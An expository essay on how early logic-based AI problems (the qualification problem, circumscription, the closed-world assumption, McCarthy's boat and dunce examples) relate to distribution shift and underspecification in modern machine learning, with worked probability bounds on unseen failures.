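# The qualification problem, the frame problem and the closed-world assumption as precursors of off-distribution failure

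## What do a rule-based program and a trained model each take for granted?

The qualification problem, the frame problem and the closed-world assumption come from the early theory of artificial intelligence and concern programs that store explicit statements in a logical language and act on what follows from them. A finite set of statements cannot describe everything in the world, and between 1969 and the 1980s researchers described several problems this causes. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to work as intended. The frame problem is that stating what an action changes does not establish what it leaves unchanged, and writing out all the unchanged facts is impractical. The closed-world assumption treats every basic fact the program cannot prove as false, so the program makes errors wherever its list of facts has a gap.

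Engineers now build most AI systems by fitting them to examples instead of writing rules, and these systems often do badly in situations unlike the examples. Machine-learning researchers mainly call this "distribution shift" or "underspecification". Their complaints sound like the older ones about rule-based programs, but it is hard to say how similar the problems are without knowing what each kind of system assumes.

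### A program that acts on what it can deduce

The logical approach goes back to John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), which proposed a program named the advice taker. Citations give the paper different years. McCarthy and Minsky's MIT progress report, *Artificial Intelligence*, places its presentation at a symposium in Teddington, England, on 24–27 November 1958. The paper appeared on pages 77 to 84 of the proceedings, published in London in 1959, and McCarthy later cited it as 1960.

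McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve the program's behaviour by telling it things, without rewriting it. The program holds a list of sentences, and a deduction routine derives their immediate consequences. Some of these consequences are commands, which the program carries out before running the routine again.

McCarthy's example is someone sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Some of the sixteen premises are facts about particular things, such as at(I, desk), at(car, home) and at(airport, county). Others are rules, which hold for anything that fits them. One rule is that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Another is that if a region is drivable, two places lie in it, the car is at the first place and I am at the car, then I can drive from the first place to the second. Given the goal want(at(I, airport)), the program chains the premises together until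 it reaches do(go(desk, car, walking)), and then it acts. The chain is a proof, a sequence of sentences in which each is either a premise or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference. McCarthy deliberately left out a premise that one can drive from home to the airport, because nobody remembers a separate sentence like that for every pair of places in a county.

In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the example's conclusion could not follow in any serious sense. A taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might do better to cancel the flight. The right action also depends on the time of day, the distance, the speed of the car and "thousands of other things". He doubted, too, that any program could separate the facts that bear on a problem from all the other facts in the universe, which is close to what philosophers later meant by the frame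 problem.

McCarthy answered that he intended the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. The program deduces an instruction to walk to the car, which is a weaker conclusion than that one will arrive at the airport. The answer is fair, but it concedes a lot, because deduction guarantees true conclusions only if the premises are true, and it adds no assurance that they are. The driving rule mentions a region, two places, a car and a driver, but not fuel.

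### Why a new fact never cancels an old conclusion

Take a program that holds two sentences and derives a third:

1. Tweety is a bird.
2. Every bird flies.
3. Therefore Tweety flies.

Suppose someone adds that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies. We would like to withdraw line 3, but we can't, because the standard systems of logic are monotonic. This means that if q follows from a set of sentences A, and B contains everything in A, then q also follows from B (if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q).

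McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives two short arguments that whatever follows from a set of axioms A also follows from any set B that contains A. The first is that a proof from A uses only sentences in A and the rules of inference. B contains the same sentences and the rules haven't changed, so the proof still works. The second argument uses models. In logic, a model of a set of axioms is a way the world could be in which every axiom is true (a "trained model" in machine learning is something different), and a conclusion follows from the axioms when it is true in all their models. Adding axioms can only rule out models, so a conclusion that is true in every model of A is also true in every model of B.

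With the penguin sentences added, the program can prove both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A programmer can rewrite line 2 as "every bird that is not a penguin flies", but then "Tweety is a bird" no longer yields line 3 unless the program is also given the fact that Tweety is not a penguin. The rule also needs exceptions for kiwis, ostriches and sparrows with broken wings. With either version of the rule, a monotonic system cannot conclude from limited evidence that Tweety flies and later withdraw that conclusion.

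Marvin Minsky, who had designed the advice taker with McCarthy, came to think that this made the whole logical approach unworkable. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) he complained that every axiom in such a system is permissive, meaning that adding one brings more theorems and never removes any. One of his examples was crossing a road. "Do not cross if a car is coming" is good advice, but a program cannot require proof that no car is coming, because such proof will hardly ever be available.

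Reasoning is nonmonotonic when a new fact can force us to withdraw an earlier conclusion, and by 1980 researchers were building formal systems for it. In McCarthy's method, circumscription, one assumes that the only things that could stop a boat from crossing a river are those that the known facts require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that in all such systems, true premises make a conclusion plausible, typical or likely, but don't guarantee that it is true.

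Logicians wanted to keep some stability, so they looked for weaker principles to replace monotonicity. The weakest is cautious monotony, under which premises that yield both q and r still yield q when r is added to them. Adding conclusions to the premises should not undo any of those conclusions. Rational monotony is stronger, because it requires premises that yield q to still yield q when r is added, provided they did not already yield "not r".

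The second principle, rational monotony, affects what a reasoner takes for granted. Suppose someone concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then drops the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. If this person obeys rational monotony, they can drop it only if the original premises already yielded "Tweety is not a penguin". In concluding that Tweety flies, they also tacitly assumed that Tweety was not a penguin, and presumably that it was not a kiwi and did not have a broken wing. Rational monotony is disputed (Robert Stalnaker published a counterexample in 1994), so not every nonmonotonic system requires such assumptions.

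Default rules can also conflict. In the penguin's case, most systems apply the more specific rule, since all penguins are birds but not all birds are penguins. Sometimes neither rule is more specific. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism, while a credulous one treats either conclusion as acceptable and leaves the choice to other considerations.

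### What a held-out test guarantees

A classifier in machine learning is a function that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y, such as "penguin". Nobody writes its rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out the usual procedure. Engineers start with a family of possible functions and a set of labelled examples from some source, which the mathematics represents as a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y). They choose a loss ℓ, a number that measures how bad a wrong answer is. Then they search the family for a function f with a low risk, the average loss over P:

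R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed according to P.

A function can achieve low loss on the examples used to fit it by memorising them, so the engineers set aside some examples at random before they begin and test the finished function on those. If it labels 97 of every 100 held-out photographs correctly, they can expect roughly the same rate on future photographs from the same source. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P; it does not cover data from anywhere else.

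A valid deduction holds in every case where its premises are true, whereas a held-out test gives only an average and doesn't show which 3 photographs in 100 the model will get wrong. For a trained model, the examples take the place of premises. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025), a report on engineering with learned components, treats the training data as the component's specification. If the source of the photographs contains no penguins, the specification doesn't include any. The held-out photographs come from the same source, so the omission doesn't lower the test score.

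By contrast, monotonicity does not prevent a trained classifier from withdrawing an answer. The answer can change when the classifier is given a second photograph of the same bird or is refitted with more examples. But the fitted function has no record of what each answer depended on, so the classifier still returns a label as usual when a photograph comes from somewhere new.

The assumption that data come from a single source has persisted through several changes of method. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied prior-fitted networks, which make predictions from tables of data without being fitted to each new task. The user supplies labelled rows and new rows, and the network returns predictions in one pass. Developers train these networks on millions of synthetic datasets, and within each dataset the labelled rows and the rows to predict come from the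 same process. When real data drift away from the labelled rows, accuracy can fall with no outward sign. One variant, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, is trained on synthetic data that change gradually. On the fourteen datasets that Nguyen and colleagues tested, it did not close the accuracy gap, and its results were measurably worse on three.

### Ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use: P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y). To sort the possibilities, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, splits the joint distribution in two ways:

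P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factors change and which stay fixed. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same definitions to recent large general-purpose models.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct labels for pedestrians stay the same. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains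 that the shift does harm, even though the best possible classifier is unchanged, because fitting to the training data favours the inputs that were common there over those the system now receives.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 0.09/0.18 = 50% chance of having the disease. In a clinic where 50% of patients have it, that chance is 0.45/0.50 = 90%. The correct prediction from the symptom differs between the clinics even though the symptom rates among people with and without the disease are the same in both.

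In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, and several authors add the condition that P(x) stays the same. If a hospital lowers its threshold for high blood pressure, the same patients arrive with the same readings, but some of them now need a different label. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this as the hardest of these shifts because the relation the model learned no longer holds. It can also be impossible to detect without new labels, because if P(x) has not changed, the incoming readings look the same as before.

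Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what x includes. Hodge and colleagues list, among the causes of covariate shift, a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. Let x be the number without its unit and y be whether the road is icy. Ice is likely at 30 °F and impossible at 30 °C, so P(y|x) changes, which makes this concept shift by definition. If x also includes the unit, P(y|x) stays the same.

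The last case is a category that the training data never contained. For example, a car trained for European roads may meet a Chinese traffic sign. In symbols, some label y has P_train(y) = 0 and P_test(y) > 0. Hodge and colleagues classify this as label shift, and other authors call it semantic shift. The clinic's training data held both sorts of patient in the wrong proportions, but changing the proportions can't help here because the new sign lies outside the support of the training distribution, the set of situations to which it gives non-zero probability. Inputs can also lie outside the support, for example if the training images include no night scenes. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, rules out such cases at the start by assuming that whatever has probability zero in training also has probability zero in use, and admits that this is a rather strong assumption.

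Underspecification is a separate problem, in which a training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

Machine learning has borrowed the phrase "closed-world assumption" from logic. Hodge and colleagues note that it is used for the assumption that training, testing and use all share one distribution. The shared phrase shows little about how closely the two fields' problems are related. The rule with no clause about fuel and the classifier with no photographs of penguins may have the same problem in different forms, in which case a remedy for one should translate into a remedy for the other. The problems may instead be related, because both arise from finite knowledge of an open world, and still need quite different remedies. Or they may be alike only in how people describe them.

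## Why can the exceptions to a rule never be listed in full?

The advice taker's driving rule has no clause about fuel. A programmer can add one, but somebody will then point out that the battery may be flat or the road closed. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, named this the qualification problem. His example is a rule that if things get into a boat at one point on a shore, the boat goes to another point and they get out, then they will be at the second point. The rule is false because a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. If we add clauses for leaks and oars, a critic can ask for another about the exhaust stack of a diesel boat, which a passing hawk might block by dropping a cow turd into it.

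Three years later, McCarthy's *Circumscription* described the rowboat's requirements in more detail. It needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. The program has to establish each requirement before it can use the rule, so a long list makes the rule almost impossible to apply. Adding requirements also never makes the rule true, because anyone can still think of one that isn't on the list.

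### The inventive dunce

The same paper discusses the *Missionaries and Cannibals* puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. Saul Amarel had shown that a program can solve this by tracking the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, which go from 331 to 000 in eleven crossings. McCarthy wanted to know what justifies the step from the English puzzle to those three numbers.

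He imagined giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. You object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, and this "dunce" replies that it doesn't rule one out. You rule out bridges, and the dunce proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat. When you give up and explain the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. You deal with that, and the dunce suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

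Nothing in the puzzle contradicts any of this, so we can't refute the dunce by deduction. We could add that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy considered that cheating, since people solve the puzzle without being told these things.

A tempting reply is to assume that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions. That removes the bridge and the helicopter, but it removes the oars as well. McCarthy therefore wanted the program to have the general rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and to assume that there are no such "somethings" except those that the known facts require. A missing oar then counts as one of the somethings, and the program assumes it away. The price is a language in which "something wrong with the boat" is a kind of object. (McCarthy didn't think probabilities could do this job, partly because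 nobody considers the sea monster at all until the dunce brings it up.)

Read literally, the general rule is almost empty, because it amounts to "a tool works unless it doesn't". McCarthy admitted this but said the rule is still useful because it can lead a program to make a plan that uses the tool. To act on the plan, though, the program also needs a way to conclude that nothing will prevent the tool from working.

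### How circumscription works

Circumscription is McCarthy's way to draw that conclusion. Let F(P) be a sentence that states all the known facts involving some property P, and let F(Φ) be the same sentence with Φ written wherever P stood. The 1980 version is this schema:

[F(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

Φ can be any expression, and we can think of it as a proposed smaller version of P. The first condition in the brackets is that the known facts about P also hold for Φ. The second is that everything with Φ also has P. If both hold, the schema lets us conclude that everything with P also has Φ, so the two apply to exactly the same things. This means P applies to nothing beyond what the facts require.

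Take the facts that A, B and C are blocks:

Block(A) ∧ Block(B) ∧ Block(C).

We choose "x is A, B or C" for Φ(x). The first condition then requires that A, B and C each be one of A, B and C, which is trivially true. The second requires that anything that is A, B or C be a block, which follows from the facts. So we may conclude that A, B and C are the only blocks.

If we add one more fact, Block(D), the first condition also requires Φ(D), which means that D would have to be A, B or C under another name. We can't derive this from the facts, so the conclusion no longer follows. This reasoning is nonmonotonic because adding a fact can remove a conclusion that followed before.

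McCarthy also gave the meaning of circumscription in terms of models. One model of the facts is smaller than another if they contain the same objects and agree about everything except which objects have P, and the objects with P in the first are only some of those with P in the second. A minimal model is one for which no smaller model exists. Every conclusion that follows from the schema is true in all the minimal models. Otherwise, some Φ would meet both conditions in a minimal model where an object has P but lacks Φ. Replacing P with Φ would then give a smaller model of the same facts, so the original model would not be minimal. However, some sentences that are true in every minimal model can't be proved by circumscription, and some sets of facts have no minimal models.

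A list of the blocks on a table can easily be incomplete. If it names three blocks, a world with a fourth is still a model of the facts. Circumscription disregards that world because it isn't minimal, but it may be the one we live in. Arithmetic doesn't have this problem. The facts that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of any natural number is one too are meant to define the natural numbers, so nothing is missing from them. Circumscribing "natural number" in those two facts gives the principle of mathematical induction.

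### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

In 1980 McCarthy applied the schema to a predicate called "prevents". His axioms named three things that could prevent a program from moving one block onto another: one of the objects might not be a block, something might be on top of one of them, or the block to be moved might be too heavy. Circumscribing "prevents" let him conclude that nothing else could stop the move. By 1984 he had a more uniform method, in which a single predicate, Ab for "abnormal", covers every kind of exception. He set it out in a draft of *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, which was published in 1986.

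Here is how it works for a boat called b. The program begins with two sentences:

1. Boat(b)
2. ∀x(Boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → CanCross(x))

Line 2 means that a boat can cross if it isn't abnormal. Deduction alone doesn't yield CanCross(b), because b might be abnormal. The two sentences leave three possibilities: b is normal and can cross, b is abnormal and can cross anyway, or b is abnormal and cannot cross. A program that minimises Ab keeps only the first, which contains no abnormality, and concludes that b can cross.

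The 1980 definition would not have given this result. It compares two models only if they agree about everything except the minimised predicate, and "normal and can cross" also differs from "abnormal and cannot cross" about crossing. The later version fixes this by letting the programmer choose other predicates, here CanCross, that may change while Ab is minimised. McCarthy compared this to a calculus problem in which we minimise one quantity by varying some others and holding the rest fixed.

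Now somebody finds water in the boat and adds two more sentences:

3. Leak(b)
4. ∀x(Leak(x) → Ab(x))

These make b abnormal in every model, which rules out the first possibility. The other two remain, and neither has fewer abnormalities than the other, so the program withdraws "b can cross". Line 4 only switches off the rule in line 2, so the program doesn't conclude that b cannot cross. To conclude that, it needs another rule that leaking boats normally can't cross, and that rule will have its own exceptions, such as a passenger with a bucket. McCarthy treats ostriches the same way. One axiom blocks the inference that an ostrich flies because it is a bird, and a second states that ostriches don't fly unless they are abnormal in another respect.

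Applying a single Ab to the whole boat is too crude, because peeling paint can make a boat abnormal without affecting its ability to cross a river. McCarthy's axioms instead apply abnormality to numbered "aspects" of a thing, so a bird that is abnormal with respect to flying still has feathers by default. The aspects are unintuitive, which he called "somewhat a blemish on the theory".

Someone also has to decide in advance which predicates may vary. In the bird axioms, things in general don't fly, so even an ordinary bird counts as abnormal in one aspect. If we let the program vary which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries while it minimises abnormality, it can remove every abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy suggested keeping decisions about what may vary in a separate "policy" database, but admitted that the idea was not very satisfactory. The draft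 includes a 27-step computer-checked proof that the things that fly are exactly the birds that aren't ostriches. A person had to supply the expressions to substitute.

### When nobody has recorded the leak

Suppose that b leaks, but the program has only lines 1 and 2. It would have the same sentences for a sound boat, so it applies its method correctly and reaches the same answer, that b can cross, with no warning or lower confidence.

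Adding line 4, the general rule about leaks, without line 3 doesn't help much. If Leak may vary, minimising Ab leads the program to conclude that b doesn't leak. If we hold Leak fixed instead, the program concludes only that b can cross unless it leaks. That answer is true, but someone has to inspect the boat before acting on it. It also covers only exceptions that somebody has already thought of, so we would again need a full list of exceptions, which nobody can write.

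Doyle (1985), in *Circumscription and Implicit Definability*, states the underlying assumption that if something were wrong, we would know about it. This can be reasonable when someone who knows about an exception has a duty to report it. In McCarthy's example, a customer orders a bird cage and gets one without a top. A judge will let the customer refuse to pay, even if nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. But if the bird was a penguin and the builder did add a top, the customer must pay for the top, because it was up to the customer to mention the penguin. This holds whether or not most caged birds can fly. Similarly, whoever sets a river-crossing puzzle is supposed to mention any bridge.

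Nobody at a real river has a duty to state every relevant fact. McCarthy wrote that in puzzles circumscription seems to be a rule of inference, "while in life it is ...". The conclusion that the boat is usable is correct only if we took all the relevant facts into account. McCarthy noted that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting, but the schema doesn't specify where to look or when to stop. In 1977 he called the question of when such a conjecture is plausible "completely unstudied". The result also depends on the vocabulary. If one programmer describes a stack of blocks with "on" and another uses "above", circumscription can lead to different conclusions from the same facts.

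The abnormality predicate is more useful after something has gone wrong. *The Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 2001) describes a robot, Robbie, that tries to move a block and fails, although nothing is on top of the block or its destination. If the program's rule allows no exceptions, this observation contradicts it. With an Ab clause in the rule, the program can infer that something abnormal happened, without identifying what, and continue to reason. In the boat example, the program could make this inference only some time after the boat had left the shore.

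### MYCIN's advice on cholera

McCarthy found a similar failure in MYCIN, an expert system (a program meant to embody a specialist's knowledge) that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. MYCIN asked about the patient's symptoms and laboratory results and then recommended antibiotics. According to *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), it did better than medical students, interns and practising physicians when used as intended, and about as well as experts on bacterial disease.

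If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy supposed that this would kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. Cholera causes severe diarrhoea, which needs its own treatment. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Nobody could have added the exception "unless the patient will die first" without extending what the program could represent.

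MYCIN did flag some gaps in its knowledge. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and when a user typed the name of a new bacterium, it returned "unrecognized response". The gap in its knowledge of cholera was more dangerous because the program recognised the word and had rules that applied, so it produced a recommendation that looked like any other.

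We shouldn't make too much of this case, because MYCIN never went into regular use, McCarthy doesn't describe any real patient who came to harm, and an intestinal infection was outside the program's stated subject. MYCIN also used rules rather than circumscription, and each rule carried out an action when its pattern matched the database. As with the boat program, though, nothing in the output showed that a consideration was missing. When asked about safety, McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it wasn't clear whether MYCIN needed any as well.

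### Better ways to handle known exceptions

Later researchers found that the qualification problem contains several problems, and they made more progress on some than on others. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith (1988) distinguished three: the program's language may be unable to express some exceptions, those it can express may be too many to write down, and those written down may be too many to check before every action. They worked on the second and third and explicitly set the first aside. MYCIN's missing concept of death is an example of the first.

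Several researchers had proposed collecting the exceptions to an action under one predicate, "disabled", and assuming it false by default, much as McCarthy did with Ab. Ginsberg and Smith showed that the exceptions soon become complicated. A robot can't move block A to the place where block B sits, so we write that an occupied destination disables a move. But if a rod joins A and B like a dumbbell, B moves away as A arrives, and the move works. So the exception needs its own exception for connected blocks. If a third block, C, sits where B would end up, the move fails, and we need another clause. The number of facts also grows quickly. With 100 separate blocks, each one has 99 occupied places where it can't go, so the program has to store 9,900 disabling facts.

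Their alternative starts from general constraints on the world, such as "two objects cannot be in the same place". To test a move, the program works out what would happen without the constraint, then checks whether the result breaks it. When A and B form a dumbbell with free space beyond B, both move and nothing overlaps, so the program allows the move. If C is in the way, B would end up in C's place, so the program rejects the move. A programmer writes one constraint instead of a growing list of obstacles, and when an action turns out to be possible, the check adds almost no computation to working out its result.

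The programmer still has to specify which constraints can block which actions. An engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, but if a driver turns the key with a potato in the tailpipe, that constraint allows two outcomes: the car doesn't start, or the exhaust blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith also remark that a potato would surely not stop the space shuttle. Their method also doesn't predict what happens when someone attempts a blocked action anyway. To predict that, the program needs a more detailed description, such as one in terms of forces.

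Thielscher objected that this approach narrows McCarthy's problem by treating the constraints as ordinary preconditions, which a correct plan must provably satisfy. McCarthy was concerned with conditions that a program should take for granted unless it has reason not to. But McCarthy's own approach also had a fault. Vladimir Lifschitz reported in 1987 that minimising abnormality can produce "anomalous" models, which have no more abnormalities than necessary but make no sense.

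In Thielscher's version, Robbie has some glue, and block A is on the table with nothing on top of it. If Robbie glues A to the table, A becomes abnormal, because nobody can move it any more. We would expect the gluing to succeed and any later attempt to move A to fail. In another story, A is abnormal from the start, for no stated reason. Thielscher's axioms then prevent the gluing, so no abnormality arises later. Each story contains one abnormality, after the gluing in the first and at the start in the second. Neither story's abnormalities include the other's, so both stories count as minimal models. A program that accepts only what is true in every minimal model therefore can't conclude that Robbie is able to glue the block. No action in the example is possible in all the minimal models, so Robbie has no basis for doing anything.

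The abnormality has a cause in the first story, the gluing, but none in the second. Thielscher therefore assumes that there are no abnormalities at the start and that none appear later unless something causes them. The program can then predict that a glued block will stay where it is, without assuming faults to avoid that prediction. Thielscher implemented the method in a programming language and used it to control robots. The method depends on hand-written causal rules, so it doesn't help with a cause that the program has no rule for.

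### Adding an exception in one sentence

If people will always discover new exceptions, it matters how hard it is to add them. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) defines its title term as how convenient it is to change a set of facts to take account of something new. In the best case we only have to add a sentence, but in the worst we need what McCarthy called "education by brain surgery", which means finding the right existing sentence, understanding exactly how it works and rewriting it.

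By this standard, Amarel's three-number solution to the river puzzle does badly. Its 32 states are quick to search, but they cannot represent oars, bridges or leaks, so a programmer who wants to add any of these has to start again. The abnormality version does much better. Adding the leaking boat required only lines 3 and 4, with no change to lines 1 and 2. McCarthy considered this ability to accept new preconditions one of the criteria for a good solution to the qualification problem.

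McCarthy tested the idea on about twenty variants of the puzzle. In one, there is a single oar on each bank, and a boat carrying two people needs both. One added sentence handles this by making a crossing abnormal if the group outnumbers the oars in the boat. McCarthy thought even this looked somewhat ad hoc and would cause trouble if someone later wanted a boat for three. In another variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. We can leave Jesus out of the count in the rule about the boat's capacity, but that means editing an existing rule instead of adding a sentence. Or we can add a sentence saying that any group able to cross can still cross if Jesus joins it. McCarthy called that a cheat, since it doesn't mention walking on water. Even changing three missionaries to four is awkward, because in ordinary logic the new number contradicts the old one.

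When a sentence is added to the puzzle in English, people have little trouble agreeing on what the new puzzle is and whether a proposed solution is acceptable. (They can still get the answer wrong. McCarthy wrote that five missionaries and five cannibals could not cross in a boat for three, and later added a note that Joohyung Lee had shown they could.) McCarthy wanted a logical language that would accept new information as easily as English does for someone with ordinary background knowledge, and he stated that the paper had not achieved this. Such a language would make exceptions easy to add, but someone would still have to notice each one, such as a leak in the boat, before adding it.

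## Is an unlisted exception the same as a change in the data?

McCarthy's program treats a leaking boat like a sound one if nobody has told it about leaks. A classifier trained only on records of sound boats may well do the same. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, connected the two kinds of failure in his February 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

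### Who made the connection

Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of the address, gave two reasons why engineers can't build a complete model of the world. The first is the qualification problem, which he illustrated with the potato in the tailpipe that Ginsberg and Smith had used in 1988. He added its counterpart, the ramification problem, which is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action. The second reason comes from learning theory. A trained model's error rate is roughly proportional to its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data. Every AI system therefore has to act on an incomplete model.

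Dietterich went on to distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is something the system represents as uncertain, such as whether a patient with a particular symptom has a disease. An unknown unknown is something the system's model leaves out.

Engineers have good tools for known unknowns. One method that Dietterich describes protects a plan against errors in the model's probabilities. It chooses the plan that does best against an imagined adversary who can multiply the probability of each next step by some factor, within an overall limit. But multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so the adversary can never produce an event to which the model assigns zero probability, let alone one that the model cannot represent.

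Dietterich began his discussion of unknown unknowns with distribution shift. His address also covers the qualification problem, but mainly as a reason to worry about unmodelled events, and he didn't compare the two problems formally.

He also divided the history of AI into three periods: known knowns from 1958 to 1984, known unknowns from about 1980, and unknown unknowns now. This is a little unfair to the logicians. McCarthy named the qualification problem in 1977, during the first period, because even a short boat trip involves more than anyone can write down.

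Dietterich credited the problem to AI researchers of "long ago" without citing a paper on it. The only work by McCarthy in his references is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer school, so he seems to have picked up the idea as part of the field's general knowledge. Eric Horvitz preceded him with his own AAAI presidential address in 2008, "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World". Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, began by summarising that address as a call to combine sensing, learning and reasoning. He presented his own address as the next step.

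Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) draw on economics to make a similar complaint. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, they argue that machine learning neglects Knightian uncertainty, named after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that can't be measured. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its standard mathematics assumes that the program will be used in the environment where it trained. They call this a closed-world assumption, but seem to have rediscovered the problem, since their more than 200 references include nothing by McCarthy, Horvitz or Dietterich.

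Specialists in distribution shift have their own standard references. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (2009) and Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012). One paper's citations can't establish what those earlier authors had read, but shift is defined in terms of P(x) and P(y|x), and a statistician could arrive at those definitions without knowing any logic. The evidence suggests some inheritance in Dietterich's case and independent work elsewhere.

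### What 1,000 safe crossings can tell us

To compare the problems formally, suppose we train a model on records of boat crossings. Each record contains a description x of the boat and the trip, a variable c that is 1 if the boat leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and an outcome y, which is whether the boat arrived. Every boat in the records was sound, so P_train(c = 1) = 0. We can split the model's risk into two parts:

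R(f) = P_train(c = 0) · E[loss | c = 0] + P_train(c = 1) · E[loss | c = 1].

Leaking boats lie outside the support of the training data, so a model's predictions about them don't affect its held-out score. A model that predicts they all sink can get the same score as one that predicts they all arrive, and more records from the same source won't change this.

McCarthy's program is in much the same position if it has no sentences about leaks. Its facts allow a leaking boat either to cross or to sink, so both systems need something beyond their facts or data to reach an answer. The program gets its answer from circumscription, a stated policy of assuming that nothing is abnormal. The trained model's answer depends on the family of functions and the fitting procedure, and perhaps nobody chose that answer deliberately.

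Often nobody records c. If leaking boats come into use and their descriptions match those of sound boats, the result is concept shift. If x includes a photograph of water in the bottom of the boat, the same leak instead produces an input outside the support. So an unlisted exception doesn't correspond to any one kind of shift.

Learning does have an advantage here, because it lets us estimate a failure rate without listing the causes. Suppose that one crossing in fifty in the training data failed, whether from a leak, a broken rowlock or a blocked exhaust, and that nobody recorded why. A model can still learn that about 2% of crossings fail.

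Now suppose we observe 1,000 crossings and all of them are safe. If each crossing fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 1,000 safe crossings is (1 − p)^1000. We set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

So we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, or one crossing in 334. If it were higher, we would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. To bring the bound down to one in a million, we would need almost three million safe crossings.

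The same formula applies to a tester who looks for failures by random sampling. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that N independent samples miss a failure region of probability ε with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. If one situation in 1,000 causes a failure, 1,000 random tests will miss it about 37% of the time.

The 0.3% bound covers every cause of failure, including those nobody has thought of, but only while the distribution of conditions stays the same. Suppose none of the 1,000 crossings took place during a flood, but 5% of future crossings will, and every boat that sets out in a flood sinks. The failure rate could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%, which is almost 18 times the bound. We can't learn from the original crossings whether floods sink every boat or none.

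A small change in conditions can have a large effect. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* also gives an example in which an arbitrarily small movement of the inputs changes the risk by 1. For a loss that counts errors, that is the difference between always being right and always being wrong. To rule out such cases, we need assumptions about how the labels depend on the inputs and how sharply the model's loss can vary.

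### Does the sea monster have a probability?

McCarthy's dunce suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat. *Missionaries and Cannibals* raises two objections to answering that this is extremely improbable. The lesser one is that we can't sensibly give a probability to the puzzle's whole situation, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation.

McCarthy's main objection concerns the sample space, the set of possible outcomes among which we divide the probability. Until the dunce mentions a sea monster, "we usually don't even introduce the sample space" that would contain it. McCarthy concluded that we still need a way to get from the stated facts to the normal situation, however much we know about probabilities.

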